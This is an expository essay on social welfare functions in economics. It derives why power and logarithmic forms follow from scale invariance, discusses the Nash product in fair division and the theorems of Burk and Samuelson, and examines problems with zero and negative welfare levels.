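Dividing by 1 − η supplies the minus sign when η is above 1. Subtracting 1 does not change the ranking for a given η, but it keeps g(1) at 0 and lets the formula approach the logarithm as η approaches 1. For p = 1 − η close to 0, Moulin uses the approximation u^p ≈ 1 + p × log u, so subtracting 1 and dividing by p leaves log u. At u = 9, the formula gives 2.457 when p is 0.1, 2.222 when p is 0.01 and 2.200 when p is 0.001, while log 9 is 2.197. Without the "−1", the value at p = 0.001 would be about 1,002, and it would grow without limit as p approached 0.

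By this approximation, the sum of u^p is close to the number of people plus p times the sum of log u when p is positive and very small. So if one profile has a higher sum of logarithms than another, it also has a higher sum of u^p once p is small enough.

### The total changes with the unit, the ranking does not

All three forms satisfy scale invariance. Multiplying everyone's welfare by λ multiplies the sum of u^p by λ^p, which is positive, and adds n × log λ to the sum of logarithms, where n is the number of people. Both changes are the same for every profile, so the ranking stays the same. The table shows the case λ = 100.

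| Function | (4, 4, 4) | (1, 9, 9) | (400, 400, 400) | (100, 900, 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of √u | 6 | 7 | 60 | 70 |
| Sum of log u | 4.16 | 4.39 | 17.97 | 18.21 |
| Minus the sum of 1/u | −0.75 | −1.22 | −0.0075 | −0.0122 |

Changing the unit changes each function's totals but not which profile it prefers. On the sum of square roots, the unequal profile leads by 1 point in the old unit and by 10 in the new one. Saying that a policy adds one point to social welfare is therefore meaningless unless we know the unit of individual welfare, and even then it is hard to say what a point is.

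### The power mean

We can avoid this problem by converting each total back into a level of welfare. The equally distributed equivalent of a profile is the level m that would be exactly as good as the profile if everyone had it. If we rank profiles by a sum of g(u), then g(m) must equal the average of g(u). For a power, m^p is the average of u^p, so m is that average raised to the power 1/p. When p is negative, the minus sign in g appears on both sides and cancels. For the logarithm, log m is the average of log u, so m is the geometric mean, which in our example is the cube root of the product. These values of m are called power means.

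*Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) lists the familiar averages that belong to the family, with the minimum and maximum as limiting cases. Their values for the profile (1, 9, 9) are as follows.

| p | Name | Power mean of (1, 9, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards +∞ | Maximum | 9 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 7.37 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 6.33 |
| ½ | (no common name) | 5.44 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 4.33 |
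| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2.45 |
| −10 | (no common name) | 1.12 |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | 1 |

The power mean of (4, 4, 4) is 4 for every p, so (1, 9, 9) is better whenever its power mean is above 4. The power mean of an unequal profile always rises with p, so each exponent makes a different equal profile as good as (1, 9, 9). Therefore no two exponents give the same ranking.

When everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same factor, the power mean is multiplied by that factor too. For example, the geometric mean of (100, 900, 900) is 433, which is 100 times the geometric mean of (1, 9, 9), 4.33. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) shows that this property nearly singles out the power mean. If an index ranks profiles in one of the three ways, has this scaling property, and equals 1 when everyone is at 1, then it must equal α when everyone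 is at α. The index is some increasing function F of the average of g(u), which in this case is g(α), so F(g(α)) = α. F is therefore the inverse of g, and the index is the power mean.

Cousins has a practical reason for preferring the power mean to the plain sum. The sum is in units of squared welfare when p = 2 and in square roots of units when p = ½, so a margin of error of 0.1 means something different for each exponent. For the power mean, it always means 0.1 units of welfare.

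### Functions that fail

The previous section showed that exponential functions are not scale-invariant. With −e^(−u), for instance, (4, 4, 4) is better than (1, 9, 9), but dividing everyone's welfare by 10 reverses the ranking. The proof fails for this function at its first step. If Anna and Ben are at 1 and 9, the level whose g-value is halfway between theirs is 1.69. After division by 10, scale invariance requires that level to be 0.169, but it is 0.422, which corresponds to 4.22 in the old unit. The exponential sum depends almost entirely on the worse-off person when welfare numbers are large, and behaves much like the plain sum when they are small. Comparing halfway levels before and after a change of unit is a quick test for any proposed g.

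A mixture of two permitted forms usually fails as well. For example, g(u) = u − 1/u adds the forms for p = 1 and p = −1. Its sum is 11.25 for (4, 4, 4) and 17.78 for (1, 9, 9). Dividing every number by 10 changes the sums to −6.3 and −10.3, which reverses the ranking. The term u dominates when the numbers are large and −1/u dominates when they are small, so the choice of unit affects which term determines the ranking.

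The same happens with log(u + 1), which people often use to avoid the logarithm of zero. It ranks (4, 4, 4) above (1, 4, 9), because 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 is more than 2 × 5 × 10 = 100. If we divide every welfare level by 10, the products become 2.74 and 2.93, so the ranking reverses. To preserve the ranking, we would have to divide the added 1 by 10 too, because it is also an amount of welfare.

A ranking can stay the same when we scale everyone's welfare by one factor, even if g is neither a power nor a logarithm. Let g(u) be log u plus 0.1 × sin(2π × log2 u), where log2 is the base-2 logarithm. This g increases, and its sine term repeats each time u doubles. If Carla's level is the same in both cases, (√2, √2) for Anna and Ben ranks equal to (1, 2), and the two still rank equal however many times we double everyone's welfare. But if we multiply everyone's welfare by the fourth root of 2, about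 1.19, (1, 2) becomes better. *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* (2014), which treats the problem as one about averages, uses only 2 and its roots, such as √2 and the cube root of 2, as scale factors. Averages that scale with these factors scale with every factor, and they are power means.

### Rescaling each person separately

So far everyone's welfare has had the same unit. The stronger condition from the previous section requires the ranking to stay the same when we multiply each person's welfare by a factor of their own. We might want this if Anna's and Ben's welfare are measured on different scales, so that we can say Anna's welfare has doubled but not that she has more than Ben.

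This condition implies scale invariance, so only the three forms are candidates, and of these only the logarithm satisfies the condition. Multiplying Anna's welfare by λ multiplies her term in a sum of powers by λ^p but leaves Ben's and Carla's terms unchanged, which changes her weight relative to theirs. In the first section's table, such a change reversed the rankings by the plain sum and by minus the sum of 1/u. With logarithms, multiplying Anna's welfare by λ adds log λ to both totals, so the difference between them stays the same.

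Ranking by the sum of logarithms is the same as ranking by the product of welfare levels. Economists name this product after the mathematician John Nash, whose bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. Multiplying Anna's welfare by 100 raises the products for (4, 4, 4) and (1, 9, 9) from 64 and 81 to 6,400 and 8,100, so the ranking stays the same.

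d'Aspremont and Gevers reach the product without assuming separability. They start from the matching result for rankings that don't change when a different constant is added to each person's number. With continuity and the Pareto condition but without anonymity, such a ranking must use a weighted sum. They then apply this result to the logarithms of welfare. Multiplying Anna's welfare by a factor adds a constant to its logarithm, so a ranking that doesn't change when each person's welfare is multiplied by a separate factor must use a weighted sum of logarithms. This is the same as ranking by a product in which each person's welfare has its own exponent, and anonymity makes the exponents equal.

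Even with separate units, people's welfare numbers still share a zero. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that zero may stand for each person's worst alternative, which need not be the same for everyone. The product therefore depends on where we put each person's zero. If we add 10 to Anna's welfare in both options, the equal profile becomes (14, 4, 4), with a product of 224, and the unequal one becomes (11, 9, 9), with a product of 891. The unequal profile's product was 27 per cent larger before the change and is now almost four times as large.

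### Dividing goods that cannot be split

The product also has a special place in dividing indivisible goods, such as houses, cars or jewellery, among several people. Each person's welfare is the total value they place on the items they receive, and an additive rule chooses the allocation with the highest sum of f(u), for some increasing f. Ideally, nobody would prefer another person's share, but that is impossible when two people both want the only car. A weaker requirement, envy-freeness up to one good, allows Anna to envy Ben only if removing some single item from Ben's share would end her envy.

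Earlier work had shown that maximising the product always meets this requirement when some allocation gives everyone positive welfare, and that no other additive rule always does. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, prove that the logarithm remains the only continuous choice of f even if the rule has to meet the requirement only in much simpler cases. One such case is identical goods, where each person values all the items equally but the value may differ between people.

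Suppose Anna and Ben share four identical items, each worth 1 to Anna and 9 to Ben. The only split that is envy-free up to one good gives them two items each, because in any other split one person has at least two fewer items than the other.

| Rule | Anna 1, Ben 3 | Two each | Anna 3, Ben 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of √u | 6.20 | 5.66 | 4.73 | Anna 1, Ben 3 |
| Product of u | 27 | 36 | 27 | Two each |
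| Minus the sum of 1/u | −1.04 | −0.56 | −0.44 | Anna 3, Ben 1 |

Giving Ben all four items scores 6 on the sum of square roots, and any allocation that leaves someone with nothing scores worse than those in the table under the other two rules, so each rule still chooses the same allocation.

The proof starts from examples like this one. For the rule to choose equal numbers of items however differently Anna and Ben value them, a second item for one person must always increase f by more than a third item for the other, a third by more than a fourth, and so on. The increase from a second item may therefore vary with the item's value, but only within a range that doesn't overlap with the range for any later item. Since the ranges don't overlap, their widths have a finite total.

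We now replace every item by two items of half the value. The second item becomes the third and fourth half-items, so its range is at most as wide as theirs combined. Halving again gives the fifth to eighth quarter-items, whose combined range is at least as wide as that of the third and fourth half-items, and so on. An endless series of groups, none narrower than the one before, can have a finite total width only if every width is zero. The increase from each further item therefore doesn't depend on the item's value. For a continuous f, this again gives g(λu) = g(λ) + g(u), the equation from which we derived the logarithm.

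Celine and colleagues attribute the product's unique fairness to its scale invariance. If everyone's values for all the items add up to the same total, identical goods no longer distinguish the product from the alternatives, because any strictly concave f gives each person two items. With other goods and at least three people, the logarithm is again the only f that always gives fair divisions. To prove this, the researchers add a very valuable item and a person who wants nothing else. The others' values for this item can be chosen to make everyone's totals equal, but the newcomer gets the item, so the original conflict remains. With two people and equal totals, all the forms with p at or below 0 give fair divisions, and so do infinitely many other functions.

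This is a reason to use the logarithm when we cannot compare one person's numbers with another's. Envy depends only on how each person values the shares, so a rule that always limits envy to one item cannot respond to Ben's numbers being nine times Anna's. But if the numbers measure welfare on a common scale, Ben gains nine times as much from each item, and someone who chooses p = ½ may think it right to give him three items despite Anna's envy.

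Even for dividing goods, the result depends on allowing any positive numbers as values. The fair-division website Spliddit, for example, asks each user to distribute 1,000 points in whole numbers. When all values are whole numbers, rescaling cannot remove the smallest unit, one point, and other rules become possible. One replaces log u with the harmonic sum 1 + ½ + ... + 1/u, which is 0 when u is 0. For identical goods with whole-number values, log(u + c) also works if c is between 0 and 1, but powers with p other than 0 still fail.

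The harmonic rule has an advantage because the product avoids leaving anyone at zero, however much total welfare is lost. Celine and colleagues give an example that works for any number of people from four upwards. With four people, the product selects the only allocation that leaves nobody at zero, with welfare levels (4, 1, 1, 1). The harmonic rule chooses (4, 0, 3, 4), which is also envy-free up to one good and where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Compared with the product's choice, one person loses one unit and two others gain 2 and 3. With ten people, the product's choice has a total welfare of 19, against 83 for the alternative, and still only one person is worse off under the alternative, by one unit.

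## What Burk and Samuelson proved

Bergson and Samuelson developed the idea of a social welfare function in 1938 and 1947 but left its shape open. The power and logarithmic forms come from separate theorems they proved in 1936 and 1965 about a single consumer choosing among goods. Burk's 1936 theorem supports the step from an additive, scale-invariant ranking to powers and logarithms. The step before it, from separability to a sum, rests on the work of Debreu and Gorman. Samuelson's 1965 theorem supports neither step.

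Bergson published both early papers as Abram Burk. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, Samuelson recalls that Abram and his brother Gus changed their surname because "Burk" did not show that they were the sons of Russian Jewish immigrants.

### Frisch's method

The 1936 paper was a reply to the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who wanted to measure how the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. In *New Methods of Measuring Marginal Utility* (1932), Frisch picks one good, such as sugar, and assumes that its marginal utility, the extra utility from one more pound, depends only on how much sugar the consumer has. A sensible consumer buys sugar until the marginal utility of a pound equals its price times the marginal utility of a dollar. So if two households with the same tastes buy the same amount of sugar at different prices, the prices show how much a dollar is worth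 to one household relative to the other. For example, if a household with an income of 100 pays 1 for a pound, and a household with an income of 150 buys the same amount at 1.5, a dollar is worth two-thirds as much to the richer household.

Frisch had first tried this on the sales and prices of a consumers' cooperative in Paris. He used the term "money flexibility" for the percentage change in the marginal utility of money when income rises by 1 per cent. Its absolute value is η applied to one consumer's income. In the Paris data, this absolute value was above 1 and fell as income rose.

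The two households in the example may live in different places or years, so Frisch divided incomes and prices by a single "price of living". R. G. D. Allen objected in 1933 that this step hides a serious assumption about how people consume (Chipman 1998, in *The Contributions of Ragnar Frisch to Economics and Econometrics*). Suppose a poor household spends 80 per cent of its income on bread and a rich one 20 per cent. If the price of bread doubles, the cost of the poor household's old basket rises by 80 per cent and that of the rich household's by 20 per cent, so no single price of living fits both. Allen did not work out what the assumption was, but Frisch did in 1936. He called it expenditure proportionality, meaning that at given prices, each good takes the same share of spending at every income.

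### Burk's theorem about one consumer

In *Real Income, Expenditure Proportionality, and Frisch's "New Methods of Measuring Marginal Utility"* (1936), Burk combined Frisch's two assumptions, that spending shares are constant and that utility is a sum of one term per good. He found that together they leave very little choice of utility function.

If spending shares don't depend on income, a consumer whose income rises by 1 per cent at unchanged prices buys 1 per cent more of everything. Because prices are the same, the ratio between the marginal utilities of bread and wine is also the same, so both marginal utilities fall by the same percentage. In an additive function, the percentage for bread depends only on the amount of bread, and the percentage for wine only on the amount of wine. Changing only the amount of bread therefore leaves the percentage for wine unchanged, and since the two percentages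 are equal, the percentage for bread can't change either. It is a constant, η, and is the same for every good.

The marginal utility of x units of a good is then a × x^(−η), where the weight a can differ from good to good. Integrating this, as in the previous section, gives a weighted power or logarithm for each good. For example, let utility be −9/b − 1/w, where b is the amount of bread and w the amount of wine, so that p is −1. When the two prices are equal, bread takes 75 per cent of spending at every income. If the price of bread quadruples, its share rises to 86 per cent, again at every income.

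The utility function √b + log w is additive but mixes a power form with a logarithmic one, and the share of income spent on each good changes with income. When both prices are 1, a consumer with an income of 8 buys 4 units each of bread and wine, while one with an income of 24 buys 16 of bread and 8 of wine, so bread's share rises from a half to two-thirds.

This argument is shorter than the proof in the previous section because it differentiates the utility function, while that proof needs only continuity. Boyd (2023), in *Homotheticity and Separability*, credits Trout Rader with extending Burk's theorem in 1981 to functions that are not smooth.

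The theorem conflicts with a formula Frisch had used in 1926, in which the marginal utility of money is proportional to 1/(log Y − log a), where Y is income and a is the income needed for subsistence. Its flexibility is 1.44 at twice the subsistence income and 0.43 at ten times that income, but under the assumptions that Frisch's method needed, the flexibility has to be constant. Chipman notes that the formula is missing from Frisch's 1936 survey of the subject and infers that Frisch had seen the inconsistency.

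### From goods to people

Nothing in Burk's argument depends on the items being goods, so we can replace them with people.

| One consumer | A society |
|---|---|
| Amount of each good | Welfare of each person |
| Utility is a sum over goods | The social welfare function is additive |
| Doubling two baskets never changes which is better | Doubling everyone's welfare in two options never changes which is better |
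| Weight of each good | Weight of each person |
| Marginal utility falls | Extra welfare counts less for the better off |

The third row matters most. Economists call a consumer's preferences homothetic if multiplying two baskets by the same factor never changes which one the consumer prefers. For the usual well-behaved preferences, this is equivalent to spending shares that don't change with income. When people's incomes replace quantities of goods, homotheticity is exactly scale invariance.

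Weights make sense for goods because bread and wine do different things for the consumer, but anonymity requires people's weights to be equal. Suppose Anna's term has weight a and Ben's has weight b. Anonymity makes (1, 9, 9) as good as (9, 1, 9). Carla's term cancels, which leaves a × g(1) + b × g(9) = a × g(9) + b × g(1), or (a − b) × (g(9) − g(1)) = 0. Since g(9) is larger than g(1), a must equal b. Without anonymity, Burk's theorem would allow a function in which Anna counts twice as much as Ben.

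Burk also assumed that marginal utility falls, which limits p to values below 1. This assumption is plausible for goods such as bread, but it is an ethical judgement when applied to people. Without it, the plain sum and powers above 1 remain possible.

Outside consumer theory, economists know Burk's family as functions with constant elasticity of substitution, a name that spread after Arrow, Robert Solow and others used such functions to describe production in 1961. The elasticity is 1/η. In a social welfare function, it measures how strongly the ideal distribution responds to differences in the cost of raising each person's welfare. Suppose raising Anna's welfare by one unit costs four times as much as raising Ben's. With η = 2, the best use of a fixed budget leaves Anna with half of Ben's welfare. With the logarithmic form (η = 1) she has a quarter, and with η = ½ she has a sixteenth.

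Some economists already apply the theorem to people's preferences. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* studies choices that affect one's own payoff and someone else's, and uses separability and homotheticity to place these preferences in the constant-elasticity family. Its subjects may favour themselves, so the weights need not be equal. With only two payoffs, however, separability in the sense of the earlier sections is automatic and does not imply an additive form. We have to assume additivity directly or add a condition such as double cancellation, which Boyd states for two goods. It requires that if (a, r) is at least as good as (b, s), and (b, t) is at least as good as (c, r), then (a, t) is at least as good as (c, s). Every additive ranking meets this condition, because adding the two inequalities cancels the terms for b and r.

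### Separability between countries only

Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975) point out in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation* that Burk considered only single goods. A similar result holds for groups of goods. In Boyd's version, utility is a sum with one term per group, and each term is usually a weighted power or logarithm of an index for that group. The index can be any smooth increasing function that doubles when every quantity in the group doubles.

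If the groups are countries, this is a position between full separability and none. The welfare of people in other countries doesn't affect how we compare two distributions within one country, but gaps between compatriots can matter in themselves. For three people, the index could be close to the Gini-type function from the second section, with its weights of 5, 3 and 1 divided by 9 so that the function equals the common level when all three have the same level.

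This position conflicts with anonymity across borders. Suppose one country has welfare levels (1, 9, 9) and another has (4, 4, 4). Their Gini-type indices add up to 8.6. If someone at 9 in the first country trades places with someone at 4 in the second, the total falls to 7.4, although the six welfare levels are the same as before. Anyone who counts gaps only within countries has to explain why this exchange is a loss.

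### Samuelson's theorem about prices

Samuelson's 1965 theorem concerns a consumer's direct and indirect utility. Direct utility depends on the quantities she consumes. Indirect utility is the highest utility she can reach with a given income at given prices, so it depends on the ratio of each price to her income. Houthakker (1960), in *Additive Preferences*, had compared consumers whose direct utility is additive with consumers whose indirect utility is additive. Samuelson (1965), in *Using Full Duality to Show that Simultaneously Additive Direct and Indirect Utilities*, asked what happens if both are additive for the same consumer.

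Suppose a consumer's utility from b units of bread and w units of wine is √b + √w, and y and z are the prices of bread and wine divided by income. The best affordable basket then gives a utility of √(1/y + 1/z). This is not a sum of one term per price, but its square, 1/y + 1/z, is. Squaring the direct utility gives b + w + 2√(bw), which is not additive. So the direct and indirect utility functions each have an additive form, but no single transformation of utility makes both additive.

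If utility is log b + log w, indirect utility is −log y − log z minus a constant, so both are sums without any relabelling. A power p in the quantities becomes a power p/(p − 1) in the prices, so the exponents ½ and −1 turn into each other, while the logarithm stays a logarithm.

Samuelson concluded that if relabelling can make both direct and indirect utility additive, both are homothetic and belong to the constant-elasticity family. He credited Bergson with anticipating this in 1936. If both are additive without relabelling, only the logarithmic case remains, in which each good takes a fixed share of spending whatever its price.

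Burk assumed constant spending shares, whereas Samuelson derived them from additivity in prices. Additivity in prices has little ethical appeal. In a society, the "price" of Anna's welfare would be the cost of raising it by one unit, and the condition would restrict how the best achievable social welfare depends on such costs. There is no obvious reason why a ranking of welfare profiles should meet this condition, but there is a good reason why it should not depend on the choice of unit. Welfare economics therefore needs Burk's theorem, which assumes scale invariance.

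### What the 1969 correction changed

John Hicks found exceptions to the 1965 theorem, and Samuelson amended it in *Corrected Formulation of Direct and Indirect Additivity* (1969). Chipman explains that the exceptions involve "parallel" preferences, under which extra income goes to one good.

For example, let utility be w + 2 log b, where w is wine and b is bread. At prices of 1, a consumer with an income of 8 buys 2 of bread and 6 of wine, and with an income of 16 she buys 2 of bread and 14 of wine. Her spending shares change with income, so she doesn't belong to the constant-elasticity family. But her indirect utility is also a sum with one term for each price. Up to a constant, it is (1/z + 2 log z) − 2 log y, where z and y are the prices of wine and bread divided by income. Her direct and indirect utilities are therefore both sums without relabelling, contrary to both of Samuelson's conclusions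 in 1965.

The corrected theorem must therefore exclude such cases before concluding that the preferences are homothetic. Burk's theorem never had this gap, because constant spending shares rule out parallel preferences. A social welfare function of this kind would add Carla's welfare to the logarithms of everyone else's, which violates both anonymity and scale invariance.

In *Self-Dual Preferences*, Sato (1976) solved the related open question of which preferences have exactly the same function for direct and indirect utility. Sato also notes that homogeneity and separability are compatible with both forms of utility, whereas both can be additive only for limited classes of functions.

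### The "Bergson family" and real spending

Pollak (1971), in *Additive Utility Functions and Linear Engel Curves*, treats Burk's theorem, that additive utility and expenditure proportionality lead to the "Bergson family", as well known. He thought proportionality useful for some problems, such as deriving total consumption from a utility function over time. He saw little merit in it for the study of demand, "even as a first approximation", because it implies that a 1 per cent rise in income raises spending on every good by 1 per cent, whereas households spend a smaller share on food as they get richer. Pollak therefore studied additive functions in which spending on each good is a straight line in income that need not pass through zero.

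Samuelson objected in 1947 that additivity was too strong, because it implies that we could work out all of a consumer's preferences from how her purchases change with income at two sets of prices. Arrow answered in 1960 that sharp implications are a virtue so long as the evidence doesn't refute them, and in 1974 Samuelson wrote that Arrow might well be right.

That same year Deaton (1974), in *A Reconsideration of the Empirical Implications of Additive Preferences*, argued that the evidence did refute them. If direct utility is additive, the ratio of a good's price response to its income response must be nearly the same for every good. Deaton found no such pattern in British purchases of 37 commodities from 1954 to 1970.

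Rail travel shows what goes wrong when we impose the pattern anyway. Its relative price was rising, and people travelled less by train although their incomes were growing. To match a strong response to price, an additive model would need a strong response to income, which would predict more travel as incomes grew. To fit the decline, the model must treat rail travel as something people buy less of as they get richer, but then it also predicts that they travel more when fares rise. When Deaton fitted a standard additive model, almost a quarter of the 37 goods came out this way.

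These findings are good reasons not to use Burk's functions to predict shopping. They don't count against using the same functions as social welfare functions, because the theorem only states what follows if its conditions hold. Shoppers' behaviour doesn't meet those conditions, but for a society they are requirements that someone adopts for ethical reasons. The demand for rail travel cannot show whether Carla's welfare should affect a choice between Anna and Ben. Spending shares also change with income because bread and wine meet different needs, whereas anonymity rules out treating people as if they were different goods.

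Frisch made a similar separation himself. In the income tax chapter of his 1932 book, he insisted that his curve could not show whether a progressive tax was just until someone chose a definition of justice.

### Who stated the result for welfare

The mathematics is slightly older than Burk's paper. Chipman points out in a footnote that Burk's formula, converted into an average, is the weighted mean that G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya defined in their 1934 book *Inequalities*. They also proved the previous section's result that an average built from a function g scales with its entries only if it is a power mean. Burk added the connection between such formulas and how a consumer spends.

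Tyson (2013), in *Preference symmetries, partial differential equations, and functional forms for utility*, proves that smooth preferences can be represented by both a homogeneous utility function and an additive one if and only if they belong to the constant-elasticity family. A utility function is homogeneous if multiplying every quantity by the same factor multiplies utility by a fixed power of that factor.

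Kevin Roberts stated the result for social welfare in 1980, in a study of which rankings are possible under different assumptions about comparing people's welfare. In 1982, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson dropped the restriction to positive welfare levels, which both Burk's formulas and the previous section's proof require.

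## Checking the welfare numbers before applying the forms

The power and logarithmic forms apply to positive numbers that measure welfare from a meaningful zero, for a fixed group of people. Real data often don't meet these conditions. The zero may be arbitrary, some lives may be worse than no life, the numbers may measure income rather than welfare, or the options may contain different numbers of people. The formulas usually return an answer anyway, so the errors are easy to miss.

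### Welfare close to zero

When welfare levels start at (4, 4, 4) and Anna's falls, the amount Ben and Carla must gain to make up for her loss depends on the form.

With the sum of square roots, Anna's term can fall only from 2 to 0, and (0, 9, 9) is exactly as good as (4, 4, 4). With the sum of logarithms, her term can fall without limit, but the other terms can also rise without limit. If she drops to 0.04, a hundredth of her old level, Ben and Carla can make up for it by each having ten times as much as before. With minus the sum of 1/u, Ben's and Carla's terms are always below 0. The total for (4, 4, 4) is −0.75, so once Anna is at 4/3 or lower, no gain to Ben and Carla can make up for her loss.

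Negative powers are therefore very sensitive to mistakes in the lowest numbers. Suppose Anna's true welfare is 0.5 but a survey records 0.01. Her term becomes −100 instead of −2, a difference of 98, which is as large as the combined terms of 392 people at level 4. Before relying on a logarithm or a negative power, we should change the lowest few entries by as much as the measurement error allows and check whether the ranking holds.

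Logarithms and negative powers are undefined at zero. We can still rank profiles by the product of their welfare numbers, but a single zero makes the whole product zero. The profiles (0, 1, 1) and (0, 100, 100) then rank as equally good, which violates the Pareto condition.

### Where the zero comes from

Anna's distance from zero depends on where we set the zero. With logarithms, a small gain to Anna at 1 counts nine times as much as the same gain to Ben at 9. If we lower the zero by 10, which adds 10 to everyone's number, Anna's gain counts only 1.7 times as much. If we lower it by 100, her gain counts 1.08 times as much. With a very low zero, the logarithmic form therefore behaves almost like a plain sum.

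In population ethics, zero usually represents a neutral life, which is neither worth living nor worth not living. Setting zero at the worst possible life would rule out negative numbers, but Nebel doubts that such a life exists, because we can always imagine one with more suffering. In the simplest models of income distribution, zero is a natural lower limit because nobody can consume less than nothing, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out. However, a person who consumes nothing need not have zero welfare.

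Another idea is to put the zero at the lowest level that anyone reaches in any available option. Nebel shows that adding an option nobody would choose can then reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally miserable, and we can either raise both by 1 or raise only Ben by 3. The options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the sum of square roots is 2 for helping both and 1.73 for helping only Ben. If we add a third option that makes both of them worse off by 100, the zero moves down by 100, and the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The sums are now 20.10 and 20.15, so helping only Ben ranks higher.

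Blackorby and colleagues suggest fixing the scale with two reference lives, assigning 0 to everyone's neutral life and 1 to everyone's excellent life. If Anna's life is a third of the way from neutral to excellent for her, her number is 1/3. We then need to know only how large the differences between welfare levels are for each person. The comparison between people comes from the decision to count all neutral lives as equal and all excellent lives as equal, and that decision needs a defense.

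Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, objects that calling a welfare level zero doesn't make it zero welfare, just as calling the freezing point of water 0 degrees doesn't make Celsius a ratio scale. To get meaningful ratios, we need a way of combining welfare levels. Nebel considers doing this by imagining living several lives in a row. A life has the combined value of two others if it is as good as living those two in sequence, and a life has zero value if living it in addition to another life adds no value.

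If we cannot make sense of such combinations, our numbers measure distance from the neutral level. We can still apply a power form to them, but then we are making the ethical claim that priority should depend on the ratio of these distances. That claim doesn't follow from how we measure welfare.

### What the forms do below zero

If zero represents a neutral life, a life of unrelieved suffering has a negative number. The table shows the results of putting negative numbers into the usual formulas.

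| Form | Value at 4 | Value at −1 | Value at −4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube root of u | 1.59 | −1 | −1.59 | Favours inequality among people below zero |
| √u or log u | 2 or 1.39 | None | None | One negative entry leaves society without a total |
| −1/u | −0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | Ranks a life at −1 above every positive life |
| −1/u² | −0.06 | −1 | −0.06 | Ranks a life at −4 above a life at −1 |

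Nebel argues in *Utils and Shmutils* that we can't avoid the problem by using the forms only when everyone's life is worth living, because we rarely know a policy's outcome for certain. If there is any chance that a policy leaves someone below zero, we can't calculate its expected total, or we get an absurd one. We would need a different function for such choices, and then we might as well use that function for all of them. This objection is strong for lifetime welfare but weaker if the numbers measure consumption, which can't be negative.

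### The additive form for all numbers

In *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions* (1982), Blackorby and Donaldson asked which functions remain if welfare can be positive, zero or negative. Adapting the proof for positive numbers gives the answer for additive functions.

The first step of that proof, g(λu) = A(λ) + B(λ) × g(u), doesn't need positive welfare. We can subtract a constant from g so that g(0) = 0. Putting u = 0 into the equation then gives A(λ) = 0, which leaves

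g(λu) = B(λ) × g(u)

We can also rescale g so that g(1) = 1. Putting u = 1 shows that g(λ) = B(λ) for every positive λ, so B turns products into products and must be a power, λ^r. Since g rises from 0 at u = 0, r is positive. Putting u = −1 gives g(−λ) = λ^r × g(−1). If we write −β for g(−1), which is negative, we get

g(u) = u^r if u is zero or more, and g(u) = −β|u|^r if u is below zero

where r and β are both positive. Logarithms and negative powers drop out because they have no finite value at zero. The exponent r is the same on both sides, but β can make a negative number count for more than a positive number of the same size.

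To favour equality everywhere, g must never get steeper as u rises. Above zero, the slope is r × u^(r−1), so r must be at most 1 to keep the slope from rising with u. Below zero, the slope is βr × |u|^(r−1). Since |u| shrinks as u rises towards zero, r must be at least 1 to keep this slope from rising. Both conditions hold only if r is 1.

The power form can rank an unequal pair above an equal pair with the same total welfare. With r = ½ and β = 1, two people at −9 and −1 score −3 − 1 = −4, while two people at −5 score −4.47. With r = 2, two people at 1 and 9 score 82, while two people at 5 score 50.

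With r = 1, g has slope 1 above zero and slope β below it. If β is above 1, the kink at zero is the only source of inequality aversion. Suppose β = 2, Anna is at −3 and Ben is at 5. Moving 3 units from Ben to Anna raises the total from −6 + 5 = −1 to 0 + 2 = 2. But moving welfare from someone at 9 to someone at 1 doesn't change the total, and (1, 9, 9) still ranks above (4, 4, 4), as it does with the plain sum.

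This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to give priority to the worse off among people whose lives are good. One way to avoid it is to set the zero so low that nobody could be below it, but this moves the ratios between people's welfare numbers closer to 1. Another is to give up scale invariance. The Kolm–Pollak function, minus the sum of e^(−cu), is defined for negative numbers and favours equality at every level. With c = 0.1, people at −3 and 5 score −1.96, while two people at 1, who have the same total welfare, score −1.81.

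The objection to this function is that c singles out a particular amount of welfare. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel compares c with the constant in a law of radioactive decay. Such a law contains a length of time, such as a half-life, but nobody concludes that time has a natural unit. Likewise, c can belong to the ethical theory without being a natural unit of welfare. This answers the charge that the function is meaningless, but anyone using the function still has to justify the size of c.

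### Separate units for each person

The stronger condition that singles out the product, which allows a separate scaling factor for each person, creates more problems when welfare numbers can be zero or negative. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, found all the continuous rankings that meet it. Their results depend on which version of the Pareto condition we use. Under weak Pareto, an option is better if everyone gains. Strong Pareto, which the earlier sections use, also ranks an option as better if one person gains and nobody loses.

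| Possible welfare levels | Rankings that satisfy weak Pareto | Rankings that satisfy strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | Products with a separate exponent for each person, some possibly 0 | Products with a positive exponent for each person |
| Positive or zero | The same products, with some exponents possibly 0 | None |
| Any number | One person's welfare decides every comparison | None |

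Strong Pareto already fails when welfare can be zero, because if Anna's welfare is zero, no gain to Ben changes social welfare. The dictatorship in the last row is more surprising. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a short proof whose central step needs only two people.

We can turn any pair in which Anna is above zero and Ben is below into any other such pair by multiplying Anna's number by one factor and Ben's by another. This leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so these pairs are either all better than (0, 0) or all worse. The same holds for the pairs in which Ben is above zero and Anna is below.

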